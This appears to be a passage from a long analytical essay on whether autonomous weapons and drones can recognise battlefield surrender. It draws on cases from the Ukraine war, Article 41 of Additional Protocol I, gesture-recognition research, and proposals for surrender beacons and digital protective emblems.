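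The date of surrender matters in practice because the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war, requires a captor to protect, feed, clothe and give medical care to prisoners once they are in its power. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine has to drop food and shelter to prisoners who can't move for days, whether it has to send medics to the wounded, and how other Ukrainian units will know not to shoot at prisoners who have to take a roundabout route. The lawyers conclude that Ukraine should plan for such cases and do its best. Robots have since provided one way to move prisoners. In January 2026 Ukrainian special forces used one to carry a captured Russian back from the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026), which relied on DevDroid for the story.

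The walk also exposes surrendering soldiers to attack by their own side, a danger the lawyers did not list. In October 2025 a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender in Zaporizhzhia region and killed him, according to a statement by Ukraine's southern command reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025). In February 2026 two more Russians were following a drone of Ukraine's 24th Mechanised Brigade when a Russian drone struck, killing one of them. The other reached Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took him prisoner. If Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte are right, the man killed in February was already Ukraine's prisoner, and Ukraine owed him protection that a quadcopter could not provide.

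Ukrainian officials say that Russia kills these men deliberately to deter others. That may be true, but footage of an explosion can't establish what the Russian operator believed. The official accounts are also unreliable on details. In January 2026, Ukrainians used a drone with a loudspeaker to talk four Russians out of a dugout, and a Russian drone attacked them on the way. *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reports that only two survived. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine later reported that Ukraine captured all four alive.

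### When people recognise a surrender and shoot

Judging how machines handle surrender requires comparing them with human soldiers, whose record in this war is poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Russian forces appeared to have executed at least 15 Ukrainian soldiers who were trying to surrender between early December 2023 and the end of February 2024. In one case, filmed by a drone near the village of Ivanivske, at least seven Ukrainians came out of a dugout, took off their body armour and lay face down while five Russians pointed guns at them. Three of the Russians then opened fire, although they were close enough to see that the Ukrainians had done everything the law could require of them to surrender.

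In another video from the same investigation, a man appears to be directing Russian troops while watching them through a drone's camera, with the kind of view that let other operators spot a cardboard sign. As a Ukrainian soldier begins to come out of a dugout, the man repeats the order to "take no prisoners, shoot everyone". Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the Ukrainians were surrendering, but an order to give no quarter is a war crime either way.

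Estimates of how many Ukrainian prisoners of war Russian forces have executed depend on the standard of proof. In February 2025 UN monitors reported 79 executions in 24 incidents since August 2024, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia accelerating executions of Ukrainian POWs*. In OHCHR (2025), the UN human rights office documented credible allegations of at least 35 executions in the six months to May 2025, which may overlap with the earlier count. A June 2026 press release from the United Nations in Ukraine adds at least 16 between mid-November 2025 and January 2026, and puts the UN's verified total since February 2022 at 129. Ukrainian prosecutors were investigating 306 cases in May 2026, according to Krikunenko's *Law enforcement agencies are investigating 306 instances of the execution* (2026). Ukraine's human rights ombudsman has since claimed at least 345 deaths, according to Euromaidan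 Press' *They laid down their weapons, raised their hands*. The UN's verified total is the safest minimum, and the true number is almost certainly higher, since many of these killings leave no witness or video.

UN monitors also documented Ukrainian soldiers executing a wounded and incapacitated Russian in 2024, according to *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers* (Polityuk, 2025). Courts have punished very few of these crimes. By July 2026, Ukraine had convicted five Russian soldiers, two of them in absentia (Euronews, 2026).

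These deaths don't give a failure rate to test a machine against, because neither army has published the number of attempted surrenders. But they do show that when people kill someone who is surrendering, it is often not because they failed to recognize the surrender. Better recognition software would not have saved the men at Ivanivske. A weapon that always held fire when it detected a surrender might have saved them, but a commander who orders that nobody be taken alive could have that feature switched off.

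### People did the recognising

In every successful case here, a person recognized that an enemy was surrendering. Even cheap drones had cameras good enough for this, and the machines worked well for leading people and relaying instructions. No report describes software that identified a surrender and stopped an attack. The AI in DevDroid's robot finds and follows targets, which is different from recognizing surrender.

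The people watching also had to interpret signals that no manual lists. Besides the bedsheets and the cardboard, these included notices in the windows of a house, which in December 2025 asked the Ukrainians to take the occupant prisoner. A drone operator passed on instructions, and soldiers of the 57th Motorised Infantry Brigade came to detain him.

The operators also had a motive to look, which a drone searching for targets on its own does not have. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that each prisoner was a chance to bring a Ukrainian home in an exchange.

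## Whether a machine can recognise surrender

To do what the Ukrainian operators did, software would have to find a person in the picture, read their posture, detect whether they have dropped their weapon, follow their movements for several seconds, infer whether they mean to surrender, and judge whether they are faking. Researchers have published a lot on finding people and reading posture, and much less on the other four tasks.

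No known public benchmark tests whether a machine can recognise surrender. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI for drones, describes three video collections for recognising human actions from the air, but does not present any of them as a test of surrender. Zhan and Yuan (2026) combined 21 collections of drone images into one large test in *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*. Its hundred categories include "fighting", "conflict" and "police chase", but no category covers people surrendering. Armies and arms makers may have their own tests, but outsiders have to judge from related work, mostly experiments in which people steer drones with gestures.

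### Finding a person and reading the posture

Finding people is the easiest of the six tasks, and the main limit is distance. In a camera picture that is 1,080 pixels high and covers 50 degrees from top to bottom, a standing man 100 metres away is about 21 pixels tall. At 500 metres he is about four pixels tall, which might be enough to notice him but not to see where his hands are. A zoom lens helps but narrows the view.

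Zhan and Yuan report that objects in drone images sometimes measure only 10 pixels. They tested eleven general-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text, and found that the models could not do object detection, which means marking where each object is. Weapons use specialised detectors, which do much better, and the models the paper discusses date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an army could rely on a general-purpose model to tell from drone video whether someone is surrendering.

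Software usually reads posture by reducing the body to a stick figure and working from the positions of the joints. *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (Marcu, Costea and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 joints to identify which of ten messages a person is expressing. The messages include "come to me", "go away" and "we have a deal", but not surrender. In tests on drone images with actors inserted, recall (the share of real cases the software caught) stayed above 0.9 up to about 50 metres, and the software recovered most of the joints. Beyond 100 metres the results collapsed. A test with a real person covered distances only up to about 65 metres. The models can run on an Nvidia computer small enough for a robot to carry, so computing power is probably not the obstacle.

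The software may have too little time to recognise a surrender. Most of these models classify two seconds of movement at a time, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. If the drone could not make out a man's joints until it was 50 metres away, it would hit him before the software had captured enough movement to classify. A longer lens or a slower drone would leave more time, and a quadcopter that hovers before dropping a grenade can observe him for as long as its battery lasts.

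The camera's angle also matters. Perera, Law and Chahl (2019), in *UAV-GESTURE*, explain that when a camera looks almost straight down, the head and shoulders appear large and hide most of the body. Motion blur and vibration from the rotors degrade the image further. To avoid these problems, they flew a drone low and slowly, and had it hover in front of each volunteer on a road through a wheat field. Their software recognised 13 signals, taken from those ground crews use to direct aircraft, with 91.9 per cent accuracy, but it had a much better view than an attack drone has when diving into a trench.

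### Why hand-gesture scores do not transfer

Published scores for hand gestures are often higher still, but the people are very close to the camera. *HaGRID* (Kapitanov, Kvanchiani and colleagues, 2022) contains 554,800 images of gestures from 37,583 people, all between half a metre and four metres from the camera. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (Abdalla and Baidya, 2025) reports 96.14 per cent accuracy on six gestures for steering a drone, falling to almost 90 per cent at five metres. A different hand detector extended the range to ten metres. That is a useful distance for someone steering a drone, but an attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers it in about a third of a second.

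The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, scored the same method on seven hand gestures in several ways:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training and test images from the same recording session | 99.7% |
| Training on three sessions, testing on a fourth | 91.0% |
| Images from the drone's own camera, on the ground | 78.3% |
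| Images from the drone's own camera, in flight | 85.0% |

The first score is so high because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the software had practically seen the test images during training. Even the flight test was easy by military standards, because it involved only one operator, indoors, about 85 centimetres from the drone.

In flight, the software also did much worse than its average on the gesture for "back", which it recognised only about a third of the time and mostly mistook for "left" or "right". After the ground test, Salih and colleagues had predicted that the software would misread "right" as "back", but in the air it made the opposite mistake. An army that carefully measured its software's errors on a training ground could therefore encounter different errors at the front.

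When the researchers compared recording sessions, the software performed best if the hands appeared at about the same size as in training. Size seemed to matter more than background or lighting, but they treat this finding as tentative because it rests on only 12 comparisons. If it also holds for whole bodies, it is a problem for a weapon flying towards a person, who appears larger in the image as the weapon approaches.

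A surrendering soldier would be harder to read than any of these volunteers. Nobody has taught him a set of gestures for the drone, and he may be half hidden by a trench wall or turned away from the camera. The gesture experiments are also weak evidence of how the software would perform at night with a thermal camera.

### Dropped weapons and the order of events

Laying down a weapon is half of the infantry's customary signal of surrender, but there is hardly any public evidence on whether software can detect it from the air. The closest evidence is *Eye in the Sky* (2018), which describes 2,000 drone images of people acting out violence, including stabbing and shooting, taken from heights of two to eight metres. Software that can identify a person shooting may not detect a rifle lying in the grass beside someone who has stopped.

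Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, wrote *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), which he believed was the first detailed study of whether robots could recognise surrender. He suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. However, a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

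A weapon also has to follow the order of events, because a man who drops a rifle and raises his hands passes through much the same positions as one who lowers his hands and picks a rifle up. In an experiment in *DiG-Net* (2025), volunteers made about 500 judgements of gestures filmed at different distances. They were nearly perfect at short range. Beyond 20 metres they did much worse with still frames but could read moving clips fairly easily. Software that classifies one frame at a time cannot use the information in the movement.

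Watching for longer helps only modestly, because software tends to repeat its mistakes from one frame to the next. The operator in Salih and colleagues' experiment held each gesture for six seconds, which gave the software dozens of frames. A majority vote across those frames was right for 38 of 42 gestures, or about 90 per cent. If the software had had an independent 85 per cent chance of being right on each frame, the vote would almost never have failed.

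Marcu and colleagues derived a limit on what repetition can achieve. Their software predicts how a person will move next, classifies the predicted movement, and repeats the process. If it gives the same answer *n* times in a row, the probability that the answer is correct is

P = 1 / (1 + 1/rⁿ + 1/(r × g))

Here *r* is how strongly the classifier favours the correct answer over its closest rival, and *g* is how strongly the predicted movements favour it. Both are greater than 1. As *n* grows, the term with rⁿ shrinks towards zero, but the last term stays the same. If *r* is 2 and *g* is 3, the probability can never exceed 6/7, or about 86 per cent, however often the software repeats its answer. A person faking surrender tries to look exactly like someone who means it, and when two kinds of behaviour look almost the same, *r* and *g* approach 1 and the ceiling falls towards 50 per cent, which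 is no better than tossing a coin.

### What raised hands mean

The same posture can mean different things. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) describes signals that firefighters and other emergency workers could use to direct robots, including raised hands for "I need help". People also have difficulty interpreting gestures, as the argument over the two men waving from the wrecked speedboat in the Caribbean showed.

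Sparrow argues that surrender is hard for machines because it consists of intentions. He identifies three:

1. The person intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control.
2. The person intends to signal this, so that others perceive it.
3. The person intends the signal to be so clear that failing to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable.

On one account, surrendering changes a person's status, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise. Someone who signals surrender and genuinely intends to stop fighting goes from being a lawful target to being a protected person. A machine therefore has to recognise what someone means, and the right signal varies between countries and between kinds of unit.

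Nathan Wood, a researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the law requires much less. Wood points out that Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker doesn't have to read minds. Wood adds that the recognised signals usually come with acts that make a person less dangerous, such as putting down a rifle, and a camera can record those acts.

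I think that is right as a reading of the treaty, and Sparrow's third intention supports it, since people who want nobody to misunderstand them will choose an obvious signal. But obvious signals aren't always standard ones. Russians in Ukraine surrendered with a cardboard sign and with notices in a window, which any operator could understand. Software trained only to detect raised arms would have missed them, even though Article 41 also protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering.

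Wood also claims that machines can reliably recognise people laying down arms and raising their hands, and that some weapons already have this ability. Wood supports the second claim with a footnote citing two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns. In the footnote, Wood writes only that the guns "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender, and gives no error rate or distance. A gun fixed in one place also has an easier task than a drone in flight. Machines may be able to recognise surrender reliably, but this is weak evidence that they can.

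Some of Sparrow's technical premises are out of date. In 2015 he wrote that even the best computer vision could not robustly recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light. Drones now find and follow targets in combat, though not always robustly, as the Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris shows. He also expected machines to struggle for perhaps several decades to tell what people were doing. Software can already read posture well at short range and from a good angle, and general-purpose AI models can describe a scene and reason about it. No public test shows how well the newest models would interpret a surrender. The problem of fake surrenders is much less dated, because it doesn't depend on poor cameras.

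### Faking surrender to a drone

A soldier who fakes surrender to infantry takes a large risk, because they will search him and march him away. A drone that can't take prisoners has to leave him where he is. Sparrow predicts that troops would signal surrender whenever such a weapon threatened them and go back to fighting once it had moved on.

Even sincere surrenders could cause trouble. Sparrow thinks that if nobody is near enough to take them prisoner, people who surrender to a drone would be within their rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The other side might then start treating every surrender to a drone as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. Fake surrenders can also be repeated. If a unit surrenders, opens fire when the drone turns away, and then surrenders again, the weapon would have to establish that both surrenders were fake before attacking.

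An example shows how much faking matters. The numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones. A weapon meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. Its software recognises 95 per cent of real surrenders and wrongly classes 5 per cent of the other soldiers as surrendering. In a second version, 30 per cent of the other soldiers fake surrender, and the software accepts fake surrenders as often as real ones.

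| | Nobody fakes | 30% of the others fake |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldiers attacked | 1 | 1 |
| Surrendering soldiers spared | 19 | 19 |
| Fakers spared | 0 | 279 |
| Other fighters spared by mistake | 49 | 34 |
| Total spared | 68 | 332 |
| Share of those spared who are really surrendering | 28% | 6% |

Even if nobody fakes surrender, most of the people the weapon spares are still fighting, because real surrenders are rare. It spares 49 of the 980 people still fighting (5 per cent) and 19 of the 20 who are surrendering (95 per cent). An army that looked only at the share of spared people who were surrendering, 28 per cent, might conclude that the software was useless, although it had saved almost everyone who surrendered.

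Whether the weapon should hold fire depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is really surrendering, given what the software has detected. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which means attacking someone who is surrendering, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, which means sparing someone who is still fighting. The expected cost of attacking is *p* × *M*, and the expected cost of holding fire is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding fire is therefore the better choice whenever

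p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

In the first version of the example, 19 of the 68 people the software picks out are surrendering and 49 are not. Holding fire is better if a miss is more than 49/19, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm. Once soldiers start faking surrender, the software picks out 332 people, of whom still only 19 are surrendering, and the threshold rises to about 16.5. A weapon programmed to treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm would spare all 68 people in the first version. In the second, it would attack all 332, including the 19 who meant it, because the fake surrenders had raised the threshold above ten.

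Article 41 protects each person who clearly surrenders, so the law doesn't let an attacker average over people in this way. Sparrow accepts that an attacker may sometimes fire on people who seem to be surrendering, if it is reasonable to conclude they are faking. But a high rate of faking elsewhere on the front is weak evidence about a particular man. The formula is more useful for deciding how software should treat an unclear posture, such as one raised arm. If *M* is ten times *F*, for example, the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability of surrender is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

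An army can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If a drone can stay overhead, alert an operator and lead people to soldiers who will take them prisoner, a faker gains little and may be captured. This lowers *F*, so the weapon should hold fire at a lower probability of surrender. A drone without an antenna can't alert anyone, so every faker it spares can pick up his rifle again.

Sparrow discusses avoiding the recognition problem by letting weapons attack only people who are actively firing, since someone who is shooting has not surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when such a weapon came near. That would be lawful, and the pause in firing would still help the side using the weapon. But the weapon couldn't attack soldiers who were advancing or lying in wait, which is part of what armies want autonomous weapons to do. Requiring a person to approve every attack would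 also work, but the weapons would lose the speed and resistance to jamming that make them attractive. Beacons for signalling surrender would help only soldiers who carried them.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Sparrow sets out three standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender. The first requires it to do about as well as actual soldiers do in the field, including careless ones. The second requires it to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The third requires near perfection, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all, and that there is no obvious upper limit on how good a machine could become.

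The choice depends partly on moral theory. Someone who judges the rules of war by their results should accept the first standard, since replacing soldiers with slightly better machines would save lives. Someone who thinks that each surrendering person has a claim on the attacker should insist on at least the second, because an army doesn't owe that person any less when it sends a robot. Sparrow leaves the question open. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 seem closest to the second standard, since they cover what the attacker ought to have noticed.

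Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known defender of the first standard. According to Sparrow, he developed it for the wider problem of attacking only combatants, but the argument that using robots will save people if they can outperform soldiers extends naturally to surrender. Soldiers' record in Ukraine makes this argument attractive. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes a Red Cross report's point that a robot has no dead friends to avenge.

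Nobody can currently show that a machine meets even this standard, because that would require error rates for both soldiers and software, and no army or manufacturer has published either. Average error rates could also mislead. Soldiers differ, so one may understand a surrender that another misreads, but a thousand drones with the same software would all tend to make the same mistakes, such as failing to recognise a white shirt on a stick at dusk and attacking the man holding it.

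Arkin's comparison is also fair only if it is between how soldiers actually behave and how armies would actually use robots, including armies whose commanders want no prisoners.

### Tight and long leashes

Some weapons might not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash flies for a short time and chooses among a few targets already under observation, so the person who launches it can check beforehand that none of them is surrendering.

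Sparrow's example is a homing torpedo, which can run for up to forty minutes at maximum range. If the enemy crew surrendered during that time, he argues, sinking the ship would be a tragedy but not a war crime. Everyone aboard was a lawful target at launch, and nobody thinks a torpedo is immoral because it can't recognise a surrender.

A weapon on a long leash travels or waits for a long time and may attack targets nobody had in mind at launch. Sparrow imagines an underwater vehicle programmed to attack all military shipping in a wide area. A commander might estimate before launch that it was unlikely to hit a ship that had surrendered, and accept responsibility for the risk. Sparrow sees two objections to this. If the duty to take precautions is owed to each person whose life is at stake, a general estimate made beforehand may not satisfy it. Launching the weapon might also amount to denying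 quarter if the law requires armies to safeguard the chance to surrender, rather than only forbidding them to deny it on purpose.

The risk of attacking someone who has surrendered also depends on what counts as an attack. If launching the weapon means attacking everything it might hit, the risk grows with the number of possible targets. An army could avoid this conclusion by treating the weapon as a platform that launches its own attacks, but then it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Sparrow says he is undecided about weapons left to operate for long periods, though he finds it intuitively wrong to launch one that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

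By this test, a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a marked soldier a kilometre away is under tight control, since it arrives in 36 seconds. The comparison with a torpedo is weaker than it looks, though, because a ship's crew may not know that a torpedo is coming, whereas infantry often hear or see a drone, and its approach may be what makes them give up. If so, the seconds after launch are the most likely time for a surrender, and a check made before launch would miss it. Unlike a torpedo, the drone also has a camera pointing at the soldier, which makes it harder to excuse an attacker for ignoring a surrender.

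Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, offer a broader defence. They distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. On their account, even a weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian is lawful if it can be used safely somewhere, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. They also argue that the law can't demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. Enemies have fooled human attackers for centuries by pretending to be civilians, and this hasn't led to a ban on rifles. Pilots also fire missiles at aircraft they can't see, and can't read anyone's intentions when they do.

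This is a good argument against a total ban, as it was meant to be, but it concerns civilians and doesn't carry over well to surrender. A commander can choose a battlefield with no civilians on it, but wherever there are enemy soldiers, some of them may surrender. Even in an empty desert, a tank crew can surrender by turning the gun away and climbing out. Sparrow does think some uses are safe, but mostly ones where surrender hardly ever comes up, such as attacks on submerged submarines or aircraft in flight. He also thinks robots could learn the surrender signals of tanks and ships, which are more uniform than those of infantry.

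### Comparing a drone with a bomb

Wood makes a similar argument with a more recent example, in which an army wants to destroy a headquarters that contains many soldiers and five to ten civilians. It can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so it will probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The army may even have a duty to use the drone, because the law requires attackers to choose the weapon that does less harm to civilians.

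The argument is strong for civilians but weaker for the soldiers, because a drone moving from room to room, unlike a bomb, gives them time to surrender. Soldiers who hear shooting down the corridor can put down their rifles and raise their hands before the drone reaches them. In the example, the drone "is expected to kill every soldier inside", which would include these men. If they are clearly surrendering, killing them is unlawful, even though a bomb might lawfully have killed them a minute earlier.

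Wood partly concedes this in a footnote. A weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would break the ban on fighting without leaving survivors, so autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat. Otherwise, they would have to be used in ways that avoid the problem, such as in a single strike, after which the weapon can't kill the people it has wounded. As described, the drone in the headquarters can't recognise surrender and isn't used in a way that avoids the problem.

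The article's argument about information is better. The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known, so it holds an infantryman clearing a trench to a higher standard than a pilot flying over it at speed. Wood applies the same idea to machines, so the better a weapon's sensors and the closer it gets, the more its users must do to avoid attacking people who are out of the fight. A small drone that films a man from within ten metres is much more like the infantryman than the pilot. Its users can't plead ignorance if the camera captured his raised hands but nobody had installed software to look for them. Wood accepts that armies should restrict where they use a weapon because of its limitations, rather than treat those limitations as an excuse.

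In 2021 Wood and the philosopher Steven Umbrello had given context even more weight. They argued that, as autonomous weapons become far more capable than human soldiers, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be "in the power" of the enemy, and therefore hors de combat without giving any signal. Each type of weapon would need its own standard for deciding when a soldier is hors de combat in this way. Buchan takes a similar view of an unarmed soldier caught in the open.

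That approach would protect people who have no chance to signal, but it would give the software a harder job than looking for raised hands. The software would have to judge whether a man was truly helpless, which depends on whether he has a grenade in his coat or a friend with a shotgun behind the next wall. Wood's 2026 article now takes a much narrower view, arguing that an unarmed enemy can still kill and that only capture or incapacity makes someone defenceless. On that view, an uninjured soldier whom nobody has captured has to signal his surrender, and he is safe from an autonomous weapon only if it can recognise the signal.

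## Signals made for machines to read

Armies could give people a way to surrender that a machine can hardly misread, instead of improving the weapon's perception. A radio receiver doesn't need daylight or a good camera angle to pick up a code on an agreed frequency. Armed forces already use coded radio replies, known as identification friend or foe, to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. Surrender is harder to signal this way because the enemy's weapon has to recognize the code, so both sides would have to agree on it beforehand.

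### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers having every military unit carry a beacon that broadcasts an internationally agreed surrender signal. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, and it would also help their crews surrender to human opponents. Pilots might gain the most, since they now have no universally accepted surrender signal. Equipping every infantry unit, let alone every soldier, is harder to imagine, and Sparrow thinks it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could equip their members. Beacons could therefore work at best between regular armies, leaving out other fighters whose surrender counts just as much.

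Every army's weapons would have to recognise the signal, so it could hardly stay secret, and anyone with a suitable transmitter could copy it. Jamming could block it, perhaps by accident, if soldiers jamming enemy drones drowned out their own beacon on a nearby frequency. The soldier's own side would also receive the signal. According to Ukrainian accounts, Russian drones have killed Russians on their way to surrender, and a beacon would show the drone operators where to look. Commanders who fear desertion have little reason to issue such a device.

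### An emblem for several kinds of sensor

A red cross painted on an ambulance is visible only to a sensor that can detect colour. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets, attacks an object that matches two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. Paint changes none of these. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an emblem that radar, radio receivers and cameras could all detect. Most of the researchers work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and the German defence ministry funded the work.

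For a hospital, the emblem would work like this:

1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. It queries a database to check that a protected site is registered there and that the code is authentic.
4. It sends a radio query to an RFID tag at the hospital, a chip that answers when it receives the right signal.
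5. If the tag answers, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

The last check might come very late. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 kilometres for some radar bands, but a few metres to about two kilometres for RFID. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers two kilometres in eight seconds. The database query also needs a working link, which a drone without an antenna doesn't have. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, but that needs a link too. They report no trials of the proposed design.

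Medics and surrendering soldiers move around, so a database can't list their positions. For them, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a tag on every hand-held weapon and treating anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. This would protect civilians and unarmed people who carry no device. But every manufacturer would have to fit the tags, and governments would have to add them to all existing rifles. A fighter who pulled the tag off his rifle would become protected, and a soldier who had just dropped a tagged rifle at his feet might still be attacked. Hinck and colleagues think software could learn to recognise surrender from the way tags move, but they cite a study that used tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, which is very weak evidence for a battlefield. They also suggest using cameras to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, which brings back the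 problem of reading posture.

The proposal deals better with forgery. Each emblem would carry a digital certificate signed by a neutral authority such as the Red Cross, like the certificates web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The authority could revoke the certificate of a hospital that misused it, or the certificates of a whole faction. Size is an obstacle, because a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a passive RFID tag holds about one.

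Hinck and colleagues admit that an emblem that could stop weapons would be more tempting to misuse than a painted one. Misuse would be hard to photograph, and the attackers might never learn why their drone had turned away. Even if a person reviewed each case, a false emblem would delay the attack and give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down. An enemy could jam a real hospital's signal. An army could also disable emblem detection in its own weapons and blame a software fault.

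### Recognising the signals people already use

Jason Scholz, an Australian defence researcher, and Jai Galliott proposed in 2018 that weapons should at least recognise what they must not attack. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues develop the idea in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) under the name "MinAI", for a minimally just machine. It would call off an attack if it detected a protected symbol, a protected place or a basic sign of surrender, which could include a beacon, but it would never decide that an attack was justified.

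Under this proposal nobody has to carry anything new, and an insurgent with raised hands has the same chance as a regular soldier. Recognising a surrender then depends entirely on the camera. Two companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran trials for an Australian research centre. Greatly magnified images from the trials show software correctly labelling a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up, separately from a Kalashnikov rifle. These examples are promising, but they don't establish how often the software is right or from how far away.

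Devitt and colleagues argue that such software would catch human errors. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, most of which happened because someone missed signs of civilians or mistook them for fighters. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although it had reported its location and was on a no-strike list. An automatic check might have helped, since people in a hurry don't always consult such lists. A machine that can only veto attacks can do little harm to protected people unless operators come to rely on it and stop checking for themselves.

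A camera still works when radios are jammed, but people can fake the signals it reads. Devitt and colleagues suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately fooling the software.

Devitt and colleagues also describe Whiteflag, a protocol for sending messages about protected people and places through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Soldiers could announce a surrender by text message or beacon, and each army would decide how far to trust the sender. They suggest this might have saved Iraqi soldiers in 1991. It might have helped units that had a working connection and decided to surrender hours ahead, but it would hardly have helped men once a plough tank had reached their trench. Whiteflag had reached level five on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, which means it worked but still needed operational testing.

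### The Red Cross digital emblem

The most developed attempt at an authenticated protective signal is the Red Cross's digital emblem, which is unrelated to surrender. It would mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that military hackers would know to leave them alone, as the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM.

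The digital emblem was still a prototype in 2026. The ICRC began a second phase on 9 July, meant to turn the project into something organisations can use, and its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said that no recognised digital emblem yet existed. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the prototype still needed testing, standardisation and validation, and that nobody had settled who would certify humanitarian organisations. The technical requirements, set out in *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), were still a draft that month. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has scheduled a technical report for January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

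A surrender beacon could borrow the idea of a signal that the other side can check against an authority it trusts. But a hospital stays a hospital for months or years, so someone has time to inspect it and vouch for it, while a soldier becomes protected in the few seconds it takes to surrender. A certificate could prove that a beacon was genuine and show which army had issued it, but it could not prove that the person pressing the button had stopped fighting.

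Revoking certificates, the main remedy for misuse, would also work badly. If some soldiers used their beacons to ambush the enemy, cancelling the whole army's certificates would disable the beacons of soldiers who wanted to surrender. Rebels might never get certificates, because the government they were fighting could object to any authority that issued them.

### The Human Flag proposal

The Human Flag Association, a small Swiss group, has designed a signal for surrendering to machines. The group's *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025) has three parts: a white flag or a white light blinking seven times a second, a seven-second tone at 144 megahertz, and an encrypted data packet with the person's coordinates, the time and the status "surrendered". A person without the electronics could still wave the flag. These details come from the group itself, and there is no sign that any army has adopted the signal.

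The specification needs work. It describes the tone as an audio signal, although 144 megahertz is a radio frequency far above the range of human hearing. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover almost 200 metres while the tone lasted. Anyone could copy the flag, the light or the tone, and a jammer could block the radio parts. Encryption could make the packet harder to forge, but the specification doesn't explain who would issue the keys, and an enemy weapon without the key couldn't read the packet.

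The Human Flag Association also prohibits military use unless the user signs an agreement and accepts technical checks, which can include remote monitoring. Armies are unlikely to give an outside group that kind of access to their weapons. The association also describes the signal as the mark of a peaceful person who has accepted a "Human–AI Pact". Such a person might be a civilian who has never fought, whereas someone who surrenders has to submit to the enemy's orders.

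Its founder, Giovanni Nardacci, makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on this signal. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026), Nardacci argues that deliberately leaving out surrender recognition where it is technically achievable may deserve legal scrutiny, which could extend to the commanders who approve the weapon. Nardacci acknowledges that enemies could fake gestures or inject false signals, and endorses no particular design. Buyers using the paper's checklist would ask whether a weapon pauses for verification when the signs are ambiguous, and whether anyone has written down why it can't recognise surrender. Armies could adopt those questions without agreeing on a beacon.

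### If the beacon becomes the expected signal

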